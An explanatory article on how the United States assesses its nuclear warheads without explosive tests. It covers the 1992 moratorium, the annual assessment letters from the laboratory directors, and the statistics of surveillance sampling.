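# How the United States Certifies Its Nuclear Warheads Without Explosive Tests

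## Why the United States stopped testing its warheads and what replaced the tests

The United States has not exploded a nuclear warhead since 23 September 1992. Until then, weapon designers with doubts about a warhead could explode one beneath the Nevada desert and measure the results. Since the mid-1990s, the government has relied instead on a yearly judgement by the directors of its three weapons laboratories. Each director signs a classified letter, which goes to the President, stating whether the warhead types in their charge are still safe and reliable and whether an explosive test is needed to find out. The directors base their judgements on a programme of inspection, experiment and computer simulation that officials call stockpile stewardship.

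The judgement covers a warhead's safety, reliability and performance, each of which has a fixed meaning. Safety means that an accident, such as a fire or a dropped bomb, will not cause a nuclear explosion. Reliability is the probability that the warhead works as specified when used. Performance is what it then delivers, mainly its yield, the energy of the explosion, which designers measure in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). A warhead can do well on one criterion and badly on another, since one that could never detonate would be safe but have no military use.

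### The warhead and the people responsible for it

The Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress, describes the standard parts of a nuclear weapon in *Nuclear Weapons* (2007). A warhead's nuclear explosive package contains the components that produce the nuclear energy. The non-nuclear components around it control its use, arming and firing. A weapon consists of the warhead plus fuzes, batteries and, for a missile, the re-entry body that shields the warhead as it descends through the atmosphere. The missile, aircraft or submarine that carries the weapon to its target is the delivery system.

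A ban on nuclear explosions limits the testing of some of these parts much more than others. Engineers can still shake, heat and fire the electrical and mechanical components as often as their budget allows. But only a nuclear explosion can fully test the nuclear explosive package, so the package accounts for almost all the difficulty of certifying a warhead without explosive tests.

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California design nuclear explosive packages. Sandia National Laboratories, the engineering laboratory, designs most of the non-nuclear components, joins them to the packages and works out with the military how the finished warhead fits its missile or aircraft. Sandia and one of the two design laboratories are therefore responsible for each weapon type. In 2021 Los Alamos counted seven types in the stockpile. It had designed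 five of them and was assessing four, the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 missile warheads. Livermore, its competitor, had taken over responsibility for the fifth, the W80 cruise-missile warhead, by 2005.

All three laboratories answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organised agency inside the Department of Energy. NNSA also oversees the Nevada test site and four plants, in Texas, Tennessee, Missouri and South Carolina, that together make components and assemble and dismantle weapons. The Air Force and the Navy write the requirements for each warhead type in two documents. The "military characteristics" set out how the warhead must perform, including its yield. The "stockpile-to-target sequence" describes the normal and abnormal environments that the services expect the warhead to meet during its lifetime. Strategic Command, which is responsible for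 strategic nuclear forces, picks the targets and prepares the war plan, and its commander writes a separate annual assessment. The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments, coordinates the military's work with NNSA's.

### What the explosive tests were for

The U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), gives a total of 1,054 tests, of which the United States conducted 1,026 alone and 28 jointly with Britain. Some sources still use an older figure of 1,030. Wallace (2018), then director of Los Alamos, used it for Divider, the last test, in *Developing the Annual Assessment*, though his own laboratory elsewhere calls Divider the 1,054th. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* takes the 1,030 from the 1994 edition of the official list, which the department has since revised twice. The totals appear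 to differ because the older one leaves out the joint tests. In the 2015 edition, the department also reclassified some storage and transport tests as joint ones, which would explain why the American count fell from 1,030 to 1,026. Neither total includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The department classifies each detonation by its main purpose. Weapons-related tests gathered data on nuclear devices. Weapons-effects tests, which the Defense Department usually ran, measured what a nuclear explosion does to military systems. Other detonations were safety experiments or part of Plowshare, a programme that explored peaceful uses of nuclear explosions in 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. GAO describes underground testing as a critical part of how the laboratories evaluated and certified warheads before 1992. Michael Bernardin, a former head of weapons physics at Los Alamos, recalls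 that assurance about the stockpile came "in large measure" from testing.

In the 1980s the United States carried out between 11 and 18 tests of its own each year, spread across every design and purpose. These were too few to calculate the reliability of any warhead type by counting failures. From March 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union also limited their underground tests to 150 kilotons, so for the last sixteen years of American testing, designers could not test more powerful warheads at full yield. The laboratories had always had to infer some of a weapon's behaviour from limited tests. After 1992 they had to do this without new explosions to check their inferences against.

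### The pause that Congress ordered in 1992

The United States had stopped testing once before. On 31 October 1958 it entered a moratorium that President Eisenhower had announced, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also stop testing. The moratorium lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed the same month.

The second halt came from Congress. On 2 October 1992, nine days after Divider, President George H. W. Bush signed a spending bill for energy and water projects. Amid the appropriations for levees and harbours stood section 507 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992), which barred underground tests until 1 July 1993. After that date tests could resume, under tight conditions:

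- The President first had to send Congress a yearly report containing a schedule of tests and a plan for a worldwide test ban by 30 September 1996. Congress then had 90 days in which to block it.
- The report could list at most 5 tests in any one period and 15 over four fiscal years, all on warheads in which the laboratories had installed modern safety features, such as explosive that is hard to set off by accident.
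- One test per period could concern the reliability of some other weapon, if the President certified that the test was vital to national security and Congress did not object. One could be British, and it counted towards the limit.
- After 30 September 1996 there would be no tests at all, unless a foreign state tested after that date, in which case the prohibition would lift.

Congress clearly intended a short final series of tests, mostly to make warheads safer, and then an end to testing. But President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993 and again in March 1994, the second time until September 1995, and the United States conducted none of the 15 permitted tests.

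According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since the test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996. Under the last of those conditions, the statutory prohibition in section 507 has therefore lapsed. The United States now refrains from testing as a matter of policy, which each president up to the date of that report had chosen to continue.

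### What Congress and the President put in place of tests

A testing moratorium provides no information about how warheads are ageing. President Clinton addressed this problem in 1993 with two directives. The first, which the government has never published, reportedly continued the moratorium and ordered the Department of Energy to preserve its ability to resume testing. The second set the policy for stockpile stewardship and a target of being able to conduct a test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision.

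Congress gave the programme its legal basis the same year, in section 3138 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1994. The original text, as it stood in the U.S. Code's *Stockpile stewardship program*, required the Secretary of Energy to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, from design and manufacturing to reliability assessment and certification. Congress made a safe and reliable stockpile without underground testing an explicit aim only when it later amended the text. Preserving expertise and maintaining the stockpile are connected, because a laboratory director's certification means little if nobody left in the laboratory understands the weapon, but a programme could succeed at one and fail at the other.

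Bernardin summarizes stewardship as inspection of stockpiled warheads, new experiments, theoretical work, detailed simulations, and "a deep understanding of our rich history". Los Alamos keeps a classified library of tens of millions of records, including folders on the country's past nuclear tests that contain part drawings, instrument layouts and the data acquired. Its designers use those folders to build the models and simulations behind each year's assessment, which therefore still depends heavily on the old tests. But the test data is fixed and describes warheads as they were on the day of the test, while the warheads themselves continue to age through their own radiation, chemical reactions, and the vibration and temperature swings of handling.

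### Clinton's test-ban decision and Safeguard F

By the summer of 1995, negotiators were working on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. On 11 August, Clinton (1995) announced in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* that the United States would seek a "zero yield" treaty, which would ban every nuclear explosion, however small. The United States interprets this as banning any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction and permitting experiments that stop short of one.

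Clinton said that the Secretary of Energy and the laboratory directors had assured him that they could maintain the deterrent without tests. Their assurance was a prediction about a programme less than two years old, and he said he could not dismiss the possibility that stewardship would fall short. He therefore added an annual procedure for reporting on the state of the stockpile and a set of safeguards defining the conditions on which the country would join the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces a version with six safeguards. The sixth, Safeguard F, links the yearly reports to possible withdrawal from the treaty.

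Under Safeguard F, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy take advice from the Nuclear Weapons Council, the laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command. If the two secretaries then inform the President that a high level of confidence in the safety or reliability of a weapon type they consider critical to the nuclear deterrent "could no longer be certified", the President would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from the treaty under its "supreme national interests" clause and carry out whatever testing the problem required.

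That sentence leaves a good deal of discretion. A fault does not trigger the safeguard if the secretaries think the country can do without that weapon type. A laboratory director cannot trigger it alone, since the directors advise and the secretaries inform the President. The President only declares himself "prepared" to act, and Clinton added that he did not believe he or any successor would have to make the decision. The safeguard did give the yearly reports a purpose beyond reassurance, because the secretaries would now report a loss of confidence to the President, who might act on it.

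Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. There has therefore never been a binding treaty for the United States to leave under Safeguard F. The annual reporting continued anyway. President George W. Bush reaffirmed it in 2001, and Congress then wrote it into law.

The moratorium has survived as well, though with less certainty than before. In October 2025 President Trump directed the Defense Department, which he called the Department of War, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Energy Department does the testing, already in many non-explosive ways, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile test flights. Later statements from his cabinet did not settle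 the question. On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off a large underground blast in Nevada, using a chemical explosive, to improve detection of other countries' nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, a report on that blast in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi, noted that Washington had still not said clearly whether explosive nuclear tests would resume.

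### Why officials say "assessment" and not "certification"

In *Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995), President Clinton described the new yearly duty as an "annual reporting and certification requirement". The people who carry it out avoid calling it "certification" because, as NNSA and laboratory officials explained to GAO, the word already had a technical meaning in their field. A laboratory director certifies a warhead by establishing that it meets its military characteristics, can withstand its stockpile-to-target sequence, and is compatible with its delivery system. The warhead then stays certified until someone decertifies it or the military retires it.

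The yearly exercise is therefore an assessment of whether each warhead type still meets the standards it met when a director first certified it. This distinction matters when the evidence is unclear. If certification expired every year, an undecided director would take a warhead out of service by doing nothing. Instead, the warhead stays certified until somebody acts to change that. Directors compare today's warhead with the requirements from the time of its certification, while the services and Strategic Command judge whether those requirements still suit the military's needs.

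The letters combine the two ideas. Wallace describes his as containing a statement on the laboratory's ability to maintain the certification of its warheads and bombs without nuclear testing, and a summary of current issues. The laboratories also still have to certify a changed design, in the strict sense, when they alter a warhead or refurbish it to serve for decades more. Since 1992 they have had to do so without nuclear tests.

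## What the law asks of the laboratory directors each year

The annual assessment had no basis in statute for its first seven years. President Clinton ordered it in August 1995, and officials worked out the procedure in memoranda. A committee of the Nuclear Weapons Council issued the first on 11 June 1996, according to *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles 2020), an account written at Los Alamos. The council issued its own version in March 1997, and the organisations involved kept revising the details for another five years. Any later president could have ended the assessment by withdrawing the order, until Congress made it a legal duty on 2 December 2002 in section 3141 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2003.

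Most documents cite the provision as section 2525 of title 50 of the federal code, where it stood until December 2025. Congress then moved it to section 6117 of title 10, which covers the armed forces, through the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The duties stayed the same. PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* reproduces the text as of 22 September 2026, which differs from the version in the U.S. Code's *Stockpile Stewardship and Weapons Production* (2021) only in its references to neighbouring sections.

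### Who must assess, and what they assess

Each year the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of Strategic Command must assess every weapon type, each "to the extent such official is directly responsible" for its safety, reliability, performance or military effectiveness. Under that wording, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore assess the types in their own laboratory's charge, while Sandia's director assesses the non-nuclear components for which Sandia is responsible in every type (*Labs director signs annual stockpile assessment letter*, Sandia Lab News, 2023). The commander considers the same qualities as the directors, as well as military effectiveness. The director of the responsible design laboratory, Sandia's director and the commander therefore each sign an assessment that covers any given weapon.

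Section 6117 sets no minimum level of safety or reliability; those standards come from the military's requirements documents. It also sets no automatic consequence for a poor result, so the secretaries and the President decide what to do after reading the reports.

Each director must also have a red team, with members from both of the other laboratories, challenge the assessment. Since 2009, NNSA's administrator has had the power to add dual validation teams, in which the rival design laboratory independently evaluates a warhead. The directors must summarize the findings of both kinds of team in their reports, so an objection should reach the President and Congress even if the director disagrees with it.

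### The three-part question on explosive tests

All four officials must answer the same question about underground nuclear tests, in three parts:

- Is any test necessary to resolve an issue that the assessment has identified? An official who answers yes must name the specific tests and explain why every other option is either unavailable or inadequate.
- Which specific tests, "while not necessary, might have value" in resolving such an issue, and what would that value be?
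- How ready is the United States to conduct the tests named in the first two answers, if the President ordered them?

The original 1996 procedure covered only whether a test was necessary. According to GAO, Congress's additions in 2002 included the parts on value and readiness. A weapon designer could learn something from a new explosion without needing it to vouch for a warhead, so officials who could report only on necessity would have had to keep quiet about a useful test or exaggerate the need for it. Under the present wording, they can recommend against testing and still list the experiments they would most like to see. The laboratories send these lists to NNSA and the Nevada test site, which use them in keeping the site ready to test.

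An official who calls a test necessary must explain in writing why the alternatives would not suffice, but one who finds no test necessary doesn't have to explain why the alternatives are good enough. The closest thing to such an explanation is the directors' separate statement on their scientific tools.

### What the officials must admit about their own judgement

In that statement each director reports whether the laboratory's science-based tools and methods, such as simulations and experiments, are adequate for the assessment. Laboratory officials told GAO that "adequate" did not mean able to answer every possible question about the stockpile. They also acknowledged that the directors did not always agree about adequacy, and that tools adequate at the time might not remain so. In 2021 Congress extended the statement to cover cyber assurance, or confidence that the digital tools are secure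 against interference.

A second statement covers the tools and methods that the manufacturing plants use to find and fix problems. In 2006 the laboratories read this duty narrowly, and their directors judged only whether the plants' work was good enough to let them assess the stockpile, not the plants' overall capability. Since 2021 the directors have also had to state how much confidence they have in those tools and methods. Since 2013 they have had to summarize every significant finding investigation (a formal inquiry into a possible fault) that they opened or had under way during the year.

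The broadest duty of disclosure requires each official to identify and discuss "any matter having an adverse effect" on his or her ability to judge the weapons accurately. It applies to all four officials because the law states it separately from the lists of duties for each office, although GAO's study lists it only among the commander's duties. A director who has confidence in a warhead but has seen too few inspections should therefore report both facts. NNSA officials described such a problem in 2006, when limitations at the Pantex plant in Texas had contributed to a backlog of inspections and left the laboratories less able to make a complete assessment. The pandemic may have been another. Mason (2021), in *The state of the nuclear stockpile*, quotes a line from the letter he had signed the year before as director of Los Alamos: "Every Laboratory activity has been affected to some degree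 this year." The duty depends on officials recognising what impairs their judgement, which is hardest when the cause is a gap in their own knowledge.

The commander must also discuss which other weapon types or measures could do the job of a deficient weapon type. He must summarize the major assembly releases, the documents through which NNSA releases warheads for military use and notes any limits on that use. Since 2015 he has also had to give his views on the stockpile responsiveness programme, which is meant to keep the country's warhead design and production skills in practice. The discussion of alternatives may matter most to a president, because it indicates how much the country would lose if it could no longer trust a particular warhead.

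### How the reports reach the President and Congress

The four officials must send their reports by 1 December to the Nuclear Weapons Council and to the secretary concerned, who is the Secretary of Energy for the laboratory directors and the Secretary of Defense for the commander. In practice the directors write to both. By 1 February the secretaries must send the President every report "without change", along with their own conclusions about the stockpile and any comments. By 15 March the President must forward all of it to Congress with any comments.

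A secretary who disagrees with a director can therefore write a rebuttal but cannot edit the director's report. The President and Congress can compare the two.

In 2013 Congress added a fallback in case a president kept the reports. If the President misses the March date, the directors and the commander must brief the congressional defence committees themselves by 30 March. These briefings would cover the officials' own reports, but not necessarily the secretaries' conclusions. The same amendment moved the secretaries' deadline from 1 March to an earlier date.

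### The 2005 cycle

The fullest public description of the process at work comes from GAO, whose staff reviewed the main reports and briefings from the 2005 and 2006 cycles and interviewed the people who wrote and read them. One cycle took about 14 months and produced seven kinds of report:

1. An annual assessment report on each weapon type, written jointly by the responsible design laboratory and Sandia.
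2. A red team report to each laboratory director.
3. The three directors' own reports, the annual assessment letters.
4. A report to the commander from his technical advisers, most of them retired from the laboratories, the services or defence contractors.
5. The commander's own report.
6. A report on each weapon type from its Project Officers Group, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments. It draws largely on the laboratories' findings and adds what the services know, for example from their own inspections and from work on weapons at military bases.
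7. The Report on Stockpile Assessments, the package for the President. It contains an executive summary by the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint letter from the two secretaries, and unaltered copies of the directors' and commander's reports.

The annual assessment is based on technical reports on individual weapon types. The package for the President contains the directors' conclusions from these reports, but not the reports themselves. According to Shalles, the reports summarize the most recent results of work that goes on all year, and nobody at Los Alamos runs a calculation or an experiment especially for them.

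In the 2005 cycle, the laboratories began their technical analysis in December 2004 and finished it in July 2005. They circulated between three and five drafts of each report to the other laboratories, the Project Officers Groups and NNSA. One programme manager was responsible for the technical content on each weapon type, and dozens of scientists and engineers at each laboratory helped to write or review the drafts. NNSA's instructions warned the laboratories not to turn the reports into "advocacy platforms" for particular upgrades, facilities or technologies, since a laboratory that reports on whether its tools are adequate also stands to gain when Congress pays for better ones. NNSA claimed much less control over the directors' letters, and left their format and organisation to each director apart from the contents that the statute requires.

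The directors and the commander finished their reports by the middle of October, well before the December deadline. The Nuclear Weapons Council began work on its executive summary in late September and finished at the end of February 2006. Its five members at the time included the NNSA administrator, whose agency oversees the laboratories, and the commander of Strategic Command, who had written one of the reports being summarized. The other three were senior Pentagon officials. The summary and the secretaries' joint letter passed through three levels of review, starting with officers at the rank of colonel or Navy captain and ending with the full council.

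NNSA and laboratory officials doubted that the summary was worth more than five months of work. One laboratory official complained that it repeated technical information without the necessary context. But congressional staff and a former National Security Council official told GAO that they used it to spot issues and to compare the main conclusions from year to year. The 2005 summary drew attention to two disagreements, one between the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore over whether their scientific tools were adequate, and one between the laboratory directors and the commander over the long-term need for nuclear tests. A reader could have found both by comparing the original reports, but the summary made them much easier to notice. Dropping it might not have saved much time either, because staff spent much of that time coordinating between the two secretaries' offices to get their signatures.

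### What has changed since 2005

NNSA's *Nuclear Stockpile Annual Assessment*, a public progress report, gives the dates for fiscal 2020 (October 2019 to September 2020). The sequence was similar, but the schedule was tighter.

| Step | Legal deadline today | 2005 cycle | Fiscal 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories complete their technical reports | None | July 2005 | 27 July 2020 |
| Directors complete their letters | 1 December | By mid-October 2005 | 30 September 2020 |
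| Commander completes his letter | 1 December | By mid-October 2005 | 1 December 2019 |
| Package goes to the President, then to Congress | 1 February, then 15 March | March 2006 | 1 February, then 15 March 2020 |

The fiscal 2020 dates come from two successive cycles that overlapped. The commander's letter and the package belonged to the cycle that the laboratories had finished in 2019. NNSA sent the laboratories their instructions for the next assessment on 14 January 2020, 18 days before the previous package went to the President.

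Several details in GAO's account are out of date. The council now has a month less for its summary. By 2020, according to Shalles, Los Alamos was writing three main drafts of each report, in March, April and July, and teams from Livermore were writing evaluations of four Los Alamos weapon types. Those evaluations did not exist in 2005. In 2006 the Secretary of Energy received a long briefing from the directors before signing the joint letter, while the Secretary of Defense relied on his staff. In December 2019 the Secretary of Energy, the NNSA administrator, the three directors and the commander met to discuss the stockpile. The council's chair used to be the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics. *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, which contains his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before he took over Strategic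 Command, now names the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment as chair. The complaints about the executive summary date from 2006 and may no longer apply.

The directors' letters have grown too. Mason recalls that the early ones dealt only with certification and that several were only a few pages long. From the mid-2000s they explained the technical evidence and the new tools for assessing warheads without tests, and in the 2010s they also began to cover the refurbishment of ageing warheads. Los Alamos directors typically discuss the inspection programme as well, though the statute does not require them to.

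### Why an urgent problem would not wait for the letters

This process is slow, so it is poorly suited to reporting urgent problems. Under the present calendar, a fault discovered in October would miss that year's letters from the directors. If it were reported only in the next year's letters, the President would read of it about sixteen months after its discovery.

Defense and energy officials told GAO that if a problem arose that only a nuclear test could resolve, they would notify the two secretaries and the President immediately, outside the annual process. A senior congressional official agreed that Congress should also be told directly. The officials considered the annual reports, which describe the stockpile over a particular period, a poor tool for urgent problems. One Defense Department official added that preparing a test could take 18 months or more, longer than the annual cycle,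 so the reports would eventually record any decision to test.

Section 6117 does not require reports between annual cycles. The assurance that GAO received describes what officials expected to do, and it concerns problems that only a test could settle. The laboratories would first consider several lesser remedies, such as replacing a component. If a fault reduces confidence in a warhead without raising the question of a test, the President may first learn of it from the annual letter.

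### What the public can know of the result

Congress requires the secretaries and the President to send their packages "in classified form only". In October 2000 it had already applied the same rule to any certification that either secretary sends the President about confidence in a weapon type. Secrecy was looser at first, since several of the early Los Alamos letters that Mason describes were unclassified. A public list of the doubts about each warhead would interest an adversary, but secrecy also means that only people with clearances can check whether an official's public summary accurately reflects the letters.

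The laboratories publicly announce when their directors sign, and officials give the overall result in testimony. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the last package before October 2025 had gone to President Trump that January. On 26 March 2026 Correll supported the most recent finding that the arsenal is safe and reliable, according to Military Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). The article calls him a nominee, but the transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) shows that the hearing was about the state of Strategic Command and Space Command, not a nomination. In May Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the same committee that the laboratory leaders and the commander had "again certified our weapon stockpile as reliable", as quoted by the Russian state news agency TASS in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear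 testing*.

More is public about how the stockpile is assessed than about the results. By 15 March each year, NNSA must send Congress an unclassified account of its stockpile plans, which is a summary in even-numbered years and a detailed report in odd-numbered ones. The summary must describe the methods and information used to judge that the stockpile is safe and reliable. The detailed report must include any concerns that would affect the administrator's ability to "recertify" a warhead (the term used in the U.S. Code), though NNSA may put sensitive material in a classified annex.

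## Finding defects by taking warheads apart

Much of the evidence behind the directors' letters comes from surveillance. Each year NNSA withdraws a few warheads of each type, takes them apart and tests the components. The programme is much older than the testing moratorium. NNSA officials told GAO that it began in 1958, while Sandia Lab News' *Stockpile surveillance program overview* dates it to the mid-1960s. In *Surveillance of the future stockpile*, a paper for Sandia, Mueller gave it two purposes: to find problems that need fixing, and to "assure that when we do not find problems, none exist". The second is much harder, because defects could exist in the warheads NNSA hasn't opened.

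### From the stockpile to the test bench

Around 2001, the Energy Department randomly selected an average of 11 warheads a year from each of nine types, or about 99 in all, according to its Inspector General's report *Stockpile Surveillance Testing* (2001). Technicians at the Pantex plant dismantle and inspect the selected warheads. They may not start on any type without a valid safety study showing that the work will not endanger the staff, the plant or its surroundings. These studies usually expire after five years.

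Eight of the 11 typically went on to a laboratory that Sandia runs at Pantex. Sandia Lab News counted more than 400 tests there, 80 of the whole weapon and 320 of alternative fuzing options and separate components. Technicians run some tests at the hottest and coldest temperatures the weapon was designed for. They also fire batteries and explosive components, which destroys them but shows how they would have worked.

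The military flight-tests the others. Pantex first replaces each warhead's nuclear explosive package with instruments. The Air Force or Navy then drops or launches the resulting mock weapon, called a joint test assembly. According to Sandia Lab News' *Evaluating nuclear weapons*, some of these assemblies carry high explosive and transmit data until it detonates. Others carry extra sensors in place of the explosive, to check whether the steps leading to detonation would have worked. In the 1990s the department also flew some W78 and W87 test units without telemetry, because such units moved more like real warheads, but engineers learned little about individual components from these flights.

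A part that only just works still passes a test of the whole system, so engineers also test components separately, often destructively. The department chose weapons for these tests by judgement from those already in the sample. GAO reported in 1996 that the annual plan for each weapon type included one pit (the plutonium component in which the fission explosion begins) and one secondary (the assembly in which fusion takes place). It also included a few detonator sets, one or two gas transfer systems and one set of high explosives.

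### What happens when a test finds a fault

If a test turns up an anomaly in a part that Sandia designed, a Sandia engineer decides whether it could affect the weapon's safety or reliability. If it could, the engineer opens and chairs a significant finding investigation. The team tries to reproduce the fault, find its cause and work out what it means for the rest of the stockpile, and then recommends what to do. It gives its results to the design groups, who decide whether the warhead needs a repair. The investigators do not make repairs themselves. If the fault lowers the weapon's reliability, the Energy Department reports this to the Defense Department.

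Finding the cause of a defect can require researching why an old weapon was designed the way it was. Designers of the early weapons often kept the reasons for their choices in personal notebooks, and many of them had retired by the early 2000s. Some older radars still used vacuum tubes, for which no spare parts existed.

The investigations were also slow. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit on Stockpile Surveillance Testing* (2006) cites the office's December 2001 audit, which found that officials sometimes took over 300 working days to confirm that they needed an investigation, though their own limit was 45 days. Most of the investigations the auditors examined then stayed open past the one-year target. In the meantime, neither department had the results readily available for judging the weapon's reliability.

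By 1996, according to GAO, the programme had tested about 14,000 weapons and documented about 2,400 findings. More than half of these were "significant", meaning engineers had identified a defect or failure. 370 were "actionable", meaning they lowered a weapon's reliability or led to some action, and 118 of those resulted in retrofits and major design changes. About 1.3% of the tests identified failures, or flaws that would have stopped the weapon from operating as intended.

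The 370 actionable findings from 14,000 weapons amount to fewer than three per hundred, but this rate is a poor measure of how much of the stockpile was defective, because one finding may concern a single damaged cable or a part that is faulty in every warhead of a type. Johnson, Keller and colleagues (1996) noted in *Stockpile surveillance*, a joint report from all three laboratories, that engineers had found problems in every type expected to be in the stockpile in 2000. The problems affected both nuclear and non-nuclear components.

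*Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, an article that the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico reposted in 2024, gives a more comforting figure. It puts the historical growth in defects at less than 1% per quarter century, which would imply a characteristic lifetime of more than two thousand years. But the article warns against relying on this figure, because doing so assumes that the future will resemble the past. Small changes in a material can build up for decades and then cause a sudden failure.

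### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a fraction *p* of the warheads of one type have a defect, and inspectors always recognise it when they open an affected warhead. If they open *n* warheads chosen at random from a large stock, the chance that they miss the defect is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 10% of the warheads have a defect, there is a 31% chance that a year's sample of 11 will include none of the defective ones, and a 10% chance that two years' samples, or 22 warheads, will include none. The programme's rule of thumb is based on this calculation. As a Sandia manager explained it to Sandia Lab News, if 10% of the weapons have a defect, there is a 90% probability of finding one of them within two years.

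Rarer defects are much harder to catch. To have a 90% chance of finding a defect that affects 1% of the warheads, inspectors would have to open about 230 of them. At 11 a year, that would take 21 years, and the first warheads opened would have been much younger when inspected than the last.

The table applies the same formula to each part of the programme. It gives the smallest share of defective warheads that each sample would have a 90% chance of revealing.

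| Sample from one warhead type | Units | Smallest detectable share |
|---|---|---|
| All warheads selected in one year | 11 | 19% |
| All warheads selected in two years | 22 | 10% |
| All warheads selected in four years | 44 | 5% |
| Flight tests over four years, at three a year | 12 | 17% |
| Flight tests over four years, at two a year | 8 | 25% |
| Pits over four years, at one a year | 4 | 44% |

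The lower rows matter for defects that only one kind of test can reveal. In November 1992 the Energy Department cut its planned flight tests of Air Force missile warheads from three a year to two. Officials told GAO that a defect which appears only in flight would now have to affect 22% of the weapons, up from 18%, for them to have a 90% chance of finding it. The formula also gives about 18% for three tests a year, but it gives 25% for two, so the officials may have allowed for something it leaves out. They considered the extra risk acceptable, but thought that fewer than two tests a year would increase it significantly.

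These percentages describe how often a sample would miss a defect that exists. The probability that a warhead type is sound also depends on how likely a defect was before the inspections. If engineers had thought there was a 1 in 20 chance of a defect affecting 10% of a type, 22 clean inspections should lower their estimate to about 1 in 200. If they had good reason to expect the defect, the same inspections should reassure them much less.

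The calculation also pools samples from different years, on the assumption that the warheads did not change in between. That is reasonable for a manufacturing fault, which is there from the start. But a fault caused by aging may first appear this year, in which case only this year's 11 inspections could find it.

### From component tests to a reliability figure

NNSA's formal definition of reliability requires a weapon to achieve its specified yield at the target, in any environment the military expects and throughout its lifetime, "assuming proper inputs". The last condition presumably means that a wrong command or a faulty missile does not count against the warhead.

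Eleven whole-weapon tests a year are far too few to measure a high reliability directly. Engineers can test a battery or a switch much more often, so the standard method in reliability engineering is to estimate the reliability of each part and combine the estimates. If every part must work and the parts fail independently, the reliability of the whole is the product of the parts' reliabilities.

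An imaginary device with 20 essential parts, each of which works 99.9% of the time, works about 98% of the time. If surveillance shows that one part works only 95% of the time, the figure for the device falls to 93%. If the designers had included two copies of that part and the device needed only one, both would fail just 0.25% of the time, and the figure would return to nearly 98%. This assumes that the copies fail independently, since a second copy from the same bad batch would add little.

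Parts also have to work together and in conditions that are hard to reproduce. Sandia can test a component under radiation and then under shock, for example, but has difficulty doing both at once. Its engineers check their computer models against experiments, then use the models to simulate thousands of environments that they could never test individually. The reliability figure therefore depends on the models as well as on counts of successes and failures.

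Energy Department officials told GAO that only a test finding can change the reliability assigned to a weapon, but that a lack of tests reduces their confidence in that figure. They could not say by how much. A warhead that nobody has inspected for years therefore keeps its old reliability figure, just as it keeps its certification, and anyone who sees only the figure will not know that confidence in it has fallen.

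### Years of missed tests

In practice, the department kept falling behind on its tests. In the four years to September 1995, it carried out only 3 of the 12 flight tests it had planned for the W88, then its newest submarine missile warhead. Pantex could not take W88s apart because it lacked an approved safety study. By the formula above, the shortfall cut the chance of finding a defect that affected 18% of the warheads and that only flight tests could reveal from about 90% to 45%. Officials were not worried about the W88's reliability, because they had tested many newly built W88s that had never entered the stockpile. Those tests provided good evidence about manufacturing but none about the effects of handling and storage.

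Other backlogs began when the department closed plants or moved work between them. Pit testing lapsed after the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado stopped production in 1989. In March 1995 the department made Los Alamos responsible for testing gas transfer valves without giving it the money to do so, and testing did not start for nearly four years. The W62, an old Minuteman warhead, was running out of telemetry packages for its flight tests, and their manufacturer had gone out of business.

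By 2001 five of the nine types had significant backlogs of flight or laboratory tests. Sandia's standard called for all the planned tests, with a minimum of 75% over four years. The W62 had completed 5 of its 8 flight tests and the W80-1 cruise-missile warhead 11 of its 16. The size of the shortfall was disputed because ten flight tests had yielded no useful information. Managers did not count these "no tests" as a backlog and did not intend to repeat most of them, citing the cost and the data they already had on similar weapons. The DOE Office of Inspector General counted them as missed. The auditors' view seems right for sampling purposes, since a flight without usable data adds no observation to the sample. Data from similar weapons may justify not repeating a test, but they are a different kind of evidence from the random sample the department had promised.

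Five years later the problem had spread. On 30 September 2005, laboratory tests were behind schedule for seven of the nine warhead types, and flight tests for six. Testing was also behind for all five main kinds of component. The W62 was furthest behind in the laboratory, with 13 of 36 planned tests done. This raised the chance that laboratory testing would miss a defect present in 10% of W62 warheads from about 2% to 25%.

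The DOE Office of Inspector General traced the delays largely to safety and security rules. Pantex suspended dismantling after a design laboratory identified an unexpected hazard. The contractor there also submitted poor safety analyses that needed reworking. A department-wide halt over the security of removable computer media kept one site from full surveillance work for six to seven months. The department promised to clear most of the Pantex backlog by the end of fiscal 2007.

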